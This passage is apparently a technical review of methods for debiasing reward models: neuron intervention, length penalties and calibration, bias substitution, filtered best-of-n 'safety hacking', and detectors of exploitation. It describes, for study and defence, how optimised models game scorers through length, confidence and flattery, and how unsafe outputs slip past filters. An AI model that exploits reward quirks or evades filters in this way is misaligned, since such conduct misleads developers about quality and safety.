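*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) intervenes on individual neurons. Its method, CIRM, uses 500 comparisons from the first RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with each of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. During scoring, CIRM holds these neurons at their median activity, so differences in the features can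 no longer affect the score through them.

In one example, a question about why leaves change colour, the scorer FsfairX gave −3.031 to a long answer with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone", and −3.047 to a short, correct answer. With CIRM, the scores were −3.125 and −3.063, so the correct answer ranked first. Both gaps are so small that, on the Bradley-Terry scale, they imply almost no preference between the answers.

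Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with two methods that correct only for length. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character. The other, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts that curve. The table covers FsfairX and a smaller scorer, GRM. In RM-Bench's easy pairs, the better response also has the more attractive format, while in the hard pairs the worse response does. The win rates are for Llama-3-8B against GPT-4 Turbo, after DPO training on preferences labelled by each scorer.

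| Scorer and correction | Easy pairs (%) | Hard pairs (%) | Win rate (%) | Win rate, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 40.2 | 44.5 |
| Length calibration | 69.5 | 67.0 | 47.6 | 39.8 |
| CIRM | 86.2 | 47.6 | 50.1 | 41.9 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 37.8 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 46.9 | 44.0 |
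| Length calibration | 59.6 | 80.1 | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 39.5 |

The length corrections raise accuracy on hard pairs but lower it on easy ones, which suggests that they replace a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones. CIRM avoids this trade-off mostly by changing less. It raised GRM's accuracy on hard pairs by about two points. It slightly lowered FsfairX's accuracy on those pairs, and the longer answer still won 63% of comparisons. The higher win rates for FsfairX are therefore hard to attribute to debiasing, and gains of under two points are within AlpacaEval's sampling error.

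CIRM adds no scorer calls once it is set up. Choosing how many neurons to fix for each feature took 100 trials, which could mean up to 100,000 scorings if each trial covered both responses in all 500 comparisons. Correcting for paragraph count lowered both scorers' accuracy on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs. Like mechanistic reward shaping, CIRM also needs someone to name the feature first, so it would not have found the triple spaces that raised another scorer's ratings.

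### Why a corrected scorer can fail elsewhere

Each correction suppresses chosen features, and whoever optimises the corrected scorer can still exploit the others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define the problem with a quantity called linear reliance. For a list of features $\Phi$, a score $R$ and a distribution of outputs $\mu$, it is

$$g(R;\mu) = \big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Phi R]$$

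These are the coefficients of the best linear fit of the score to the features, over the outputs in $\mu$. They depend on the scorer, the feature list and the outputs. For the toy scorer $R = 2c + 0.5\min(l,6) + s$, if the fit includes a constant, the coefficient on length is 0.5 per hundred words among answers of up to 600 words and zero among longer ones. If the list omits correctness and, among the shorter answers, each extra hundred words comes with 0.1 more correctness, the coefficient on length rises to 0.7, although the scorer is the same.

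The simplest correction subtracts the estimated contribution of feature $i$:

$$R' = R - g_i(R;\mu)\,\phi_i$$

Lamparth and colleagues call the outputs used to estimate reliance on feature $i$ the audit distribution. On these outputs, that reliance becomes exactly zero and every other coefficient stays the same, so a test for length bias on them will pass by construction.

The outputs that matter are the ones that optimisation produces. If training reaches its optimum, the model's new distribution is

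$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near it. Suppose the features follow bell curves in the starting model's answers, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the score is linear with weights $w$. Optimisation then shifts the average features by $\Sigma w/\beta$. Removing the weight on length, $w_1$, changes the average of feature $j$ by

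$$\Delta_j = -\frac{w_1 \Sigma_{j1}}{\beta}$$

The effect on confidence or correctness therefore depends on how each varies with length in the starting model's answers. The covariances in the table are invented, with $w_1 = \beta$ and correctness taken as true quality.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
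|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Success, with some substitution |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four rows can have the same scorer, correction and audit data, and length falls by the same amount in each. No score computed on the audit data can distinguish the rows, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every audit output. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a similar construction of four starting models. Rankings also don't reflect the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, all rankings stay the same, but training behaves as if $\beta$ had doubled.

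The proof assumes that the audit data comes from somewhere other than the starting model, as in standard benchmarks. In the bell-curve example, auditing the starting model's own answers would reveal the covariances and settle the question. This is harder with real text because strong optimisation favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, so an audit sample will contain few of them.

Measuring the optimised outputs distinguishes the four outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues compare outputs obtained with the original and corrected scorers, and record the change in true quality and in every unwanted feature that the correction did not target. This works almost by definition, because those changes define the outcomes. But it requires a complete list of unwanted features and a measure of quality independent of the scorer. If the list is incomplete, finding no increase in the listed features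 rules out substitution only among those features.

Benchmarks can still be useful despite the impossibility proof. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the optimised outputs was 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.61 with PPO. Accuracy was a fair predictor on average, but scorers with similar accuracy still led to quite different results.

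### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B for 600 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per 100 tokens and ran each version with four random seeds.

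| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

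The penalty shortened answers but harmed the model's confidence and its accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The penalty was the cause, because training without it left both unchanged. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, would have missed the harm.

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for substitution. With the 8-point penalty, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points (95% interval for the penalised model, 0.29 to 0.52), while confidence rose by only 4. The result counts as substitution rather than overcorrection only because of that rise in confidence. Shorter training answers may simply have taught the model to skip useful working. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the scorer rewards stated confidence in the new answers. They inferred it from earlier work, including the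 finding by Fein and colleagues that scorers penalise hedging. They also set the penalty in advance without estimating how much the scorer relied on length, so 8 points may have been too strong. The experiment covers one scorer, one starting model and one set of prompts.

Length may also be linked to agreeing with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery. In the training experiment, though, the penalty did not make the models give up correct answers more consistently under pressure from the user.

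### Two corrections under best-of-64

A second experiment tested two published corrections for length bias, mechanistic reward shaping and Huang and colleagues' length calibration. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five scorers each picked a winner with and without a correction. In the first two rows of the table, a win rate above 50% means that an automatic judge, adjusted for length, preferred the corrected scorer's choice more often on AlpacaEval.

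| Measure | DeBERTa | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, direction removed (%) | 54.4 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| Win rate, length calibration (%) | 50.4 | 48.7 | 50.1 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| GSM8K accuracy, uncorrected (%) | 32.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 65.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy, direction removed (%) | 36.4 | 71.3 | 68.5 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
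| GSM8K accuracy, length calibration (%) | 32.3 | 67.9 | 68.3 | 71.3 | 66.2 |

Calibration did well by its own standard, cutting the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so the calibrated scorer penalised long answers more strongly than the original had rewarded them.

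Mechanistic reward shaping did better within prompts because it builds its probe by comparing long and short answers to the same question. It clearly improved selection for DeBERTa, the scorer with the strongest length bias. Three other scorers gained less than two points on AlpacaEval and a negligible amount on GSM8K. The correction made the selected answers worse for the AllenAI model, which already leaned slightly towards short answers on AlpacaEval. The experiment did not track confidence or flattery, so some of the improvements could still come from favouring those traits instead of length.

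Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in reward models and in preference training. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these, including mechanistic reward shaping, the evidence comes from the best-of-64 experiment. Twelve reported that outputs improved after optimisation but didn't report enough about other unwanted features to rule out substitution. The other 13 did not isolate the effect on true quality. None provided enough evidence to establish a clean success, but this standard is strict, and failing to meet it doesn't show that the methods failed.

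Explanations of ordinary outputs have the same limitation as audits. A probe or attribution computed before a correction is weak evidence of which features will decide the winners afterwards. The scorer's owner could repeat the explanation on the corrected scorer's winners. Automated searches such as that of Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy could supply the list of features to watch, but the owner would then have to measure those features on the optimised outputs.

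### Rewriting the winner

Correcting a scorer requires access to its internals or at least to its scores for many outputs. A user with only a scorer and 16 candidates can instead check the winner, most simply by having a language model paraphrase it and scoring the paraphrase. If the score drops below the runner-up's, the win depended on wording. In the toy example, the plain draft scored 2.5, and the confident and corrected versions both scored 3.5. A plain-toned paraphrase would lower the confident version's score to 2.5 and leave the corrected version's at 3.5. This check works even if the user doesn't suspect beforehand that the scorer rewards confidence.

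A paraphrase normally keeps an answer's length, so it doesn't remove padding. A counterfactual rewrite can test whether length affects the score, but the change must be large enough. Cutting the 1,000-word padded answer to 600 words would leave its toy score at 4.0 and wrongly suggest that length is irrelevant. Cutting it to 300 words would lower the score to 2.5. An attribution computed at 1,000 words would also miss the effect if it considered only small changes.

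Each paraphrase takes one extra scorer call. Each double rewrite, which Reber and colleagues use to guard against a rewriter's habits, takes two. Both need far fewer calls than LIME. An explanation can still save work by suggesting which features to test, since testing 15 features on one answer with double rewriting takes 30 scorer calls and 30 language-model rewrites.

### Adding more scorers

Averaging several reward models, known as an ensemble, reduces errors that the members don't share. Suppose each of $k$ scorers has error variance $\sigma^2$ and any two scorers' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average then has error variance

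$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.6$, five scorers cut the variance by 32%, and no number of scorers can cut it by more than 40%. Developers often train reward models on similar data, so high correlations are likely.

Lamparth and colleagues review a study in which Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles with single reward models under best-of-n. A language-model judge rated the single models' choices significantly worse than the ensembles', but the ensembles kept quirks that their members shared, such as a preference for longer summaries. An ensemble of five also needs 80 calls to score 16 candidates, while a single model needs 16.

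Explanations can show whether agreement within an ensemble is good evidence of quality. Jiang and colleagues found two reward models that agreed on a response but depended on different attributes. Such agreement is better evidence than agreement between scorers that both reward length.

### Filtering before selection

Another option is to reject suspect candidates with a second learned model and then take the highest-scoring one that remains. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse this procedure for safety filters in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They use "safety hacking" to mean choosing an output that passes the filter but is unsafe. Their analysis applies equally to a filter for padded or otherwise gamed answers.

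Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same chance for an unsafe draw. With $n$ draws, the probability of choosing an unsafe output is at least

$$\big(1-\Psi_A(t)\big)^n - \big(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t)\big)^n$$

This is the probability that at least one unsafe draw that passes the filter scores above $t$ and no safe draw that passes does. If 1% of draws are unsafe outputs that pass the filter and outscore every safe output, the probability is 63% with 100 candidates and over 99% with 500.

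A filter still helps when $n$ is small. Suppose that 20% of candidates are padded, padded answers always outscore honest ones, and the filter catches 95% of the padded ones. With 16 candidates, the filter lowers the chance of a padded winner from 97% to 15%. With 100 candidates, the chance is 63% even with the filter.

| Candidates | Padded winner, no filter | Padded winner, with filter |
|---|---|---|
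| 4 | 59% | 4% |
| 16 | 97% | 15% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 99% |

High average accuracy in the filter doesn't rule out this danger. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which the average errors of both the filter and the scorer can be arbitrarily small, yet sampling enough candidates makes an unsafe choice almost certain. If each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, passing the filter and outscoring every safe candidate, then sampling about 3,000 candidates gives a 95% chance of choosing an unsafe one.

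Selection's effect on the unsafe share depends on whether the unsafe outputs that pass the filter tend to score higher than the safe ones. If both have the same distribution of scores, selection leaves the unsafe share unchanged, at about 1.2% in the padding example. An explanation of the scorer can show whether the kind of unsafe output that passes the filter also earns a high score. If it does, a developer could strengthen the filter against that kind first.

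Gentler selection also limits the damage. Wachi and colleagues measure how far a selection method concentrates on particular outputs with a coefficient $C$, which equals 1 when the method picks at random from the outputs that pass. If a share $\kappa$ of those outputs is unsafe, then

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le \kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

For best-of-n among $n$ passing candidates with no tied scores, $C$ is $n^2/(2n-1)$, which is 8.3 at $n = 16$ and 50 at $n = 100$. The alternative limits scores to a fixed range and samples with weights that rise in proportion to the score above a cut-off, which keeps $C$ below a limit that doesn't depend on $n$. With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $C = 2$, the chance of an unsafe choice is at most 11%. HedgeTune also softens selection, by finding the peak of a quality curve.

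Neither approach removes the unsafe outputs that pass the filter. Picking at random still gives an unsafe output with probability $\kappa$, and gentler selection gives up some of the benefit of a good scorer.

### Learning to detect exploitation

A filter can also learn directly from examples of gaming. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors of exploitation. Lamparth and colleagues report that answers that exploited a reward model through verbosity or through flattery had nearly identical internal representations in that model. A detector trained on one kind recognised the other, and a language model trained to exploit only one also began to do more of the other.

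This result is encouraging for detection, because a detector might catch a quirk that nobody had listed and that an explanation in terms of named features would miss. It also complicates repair, because quirks are connected and changing one can affect another. The direction of the connection varies too, since the exploiting answers combined flattery with length, whereas the endorsing answers to Reddit posts were shorter than the others.

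A detector is another learned filter, so the arithmetic of Wachi and colleagues applies to it. A detector that transfers between verbosity and flattery may not transfer to invented quotations or extra spaces. Explaining the detector's mistakes could help its developer decide which examples to add.

### Checking correctness directly

When a task's answer can be checked, a program can test it without the scorer. In the best-of-64 experiment, the uncorrected scorers chose a correct maths answer between 33% and 72% of the time. A checker with access to the right answers would succeed whenever at least one of the 64 was correct. Without the right answers, a program can still run code or test a result against the conditions in the question.

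Correctness checks can miss problems they don't test for. In the length-penalty experiment, MMLU accuracy stayed level while TriviaQA accuracy fell, so MMLU, though a sound check, gave a misleading picture of overall accuracy. A correct answer can also be badly explained. When a language model does the checking, it should commit to its own answer first, which made Zhou's judge far more reliable.

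The next table compares the checks for one prompt with 16 candidates. The scorer-call counts are calculated from each procedure and exclude the 16 calls that ordinary best-of-n needs.

| Check | Extra scorer calls | What it can catch that an explanation misses | What an explanation can show that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the winner | 1 per paraphrase | Dependence on wording that nobody suspected | Padding and other features that survive paraphrase |
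| Double counterfactual rewrite | 2 per feature | The real effect of a complete, fluent edit | Which features are worth testing |
| Ensemble of five scorers | 64 | Errors peculiar to one scorer | Quirks that all five share |
| Learned filter or detector | None, but 16 filter calls | Patterns without a name | Why the scorer favours what slips through |
| Correctness check | None | Wrong content, whatever raised its score | Quirks of tone and format in correct answers |

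The costs assume that the user runs each check once. If the user keeps generating answers until one passes, the search will favour answers that benefit from the check's mistakes as well as the scorer's. To avoid this, the user can hold one check back until the search has ended and use it only to accept or reject the final output. If the output fails, the user has to fall back on the original draft or a human decision, because searching again would make the held-back check part of the search.
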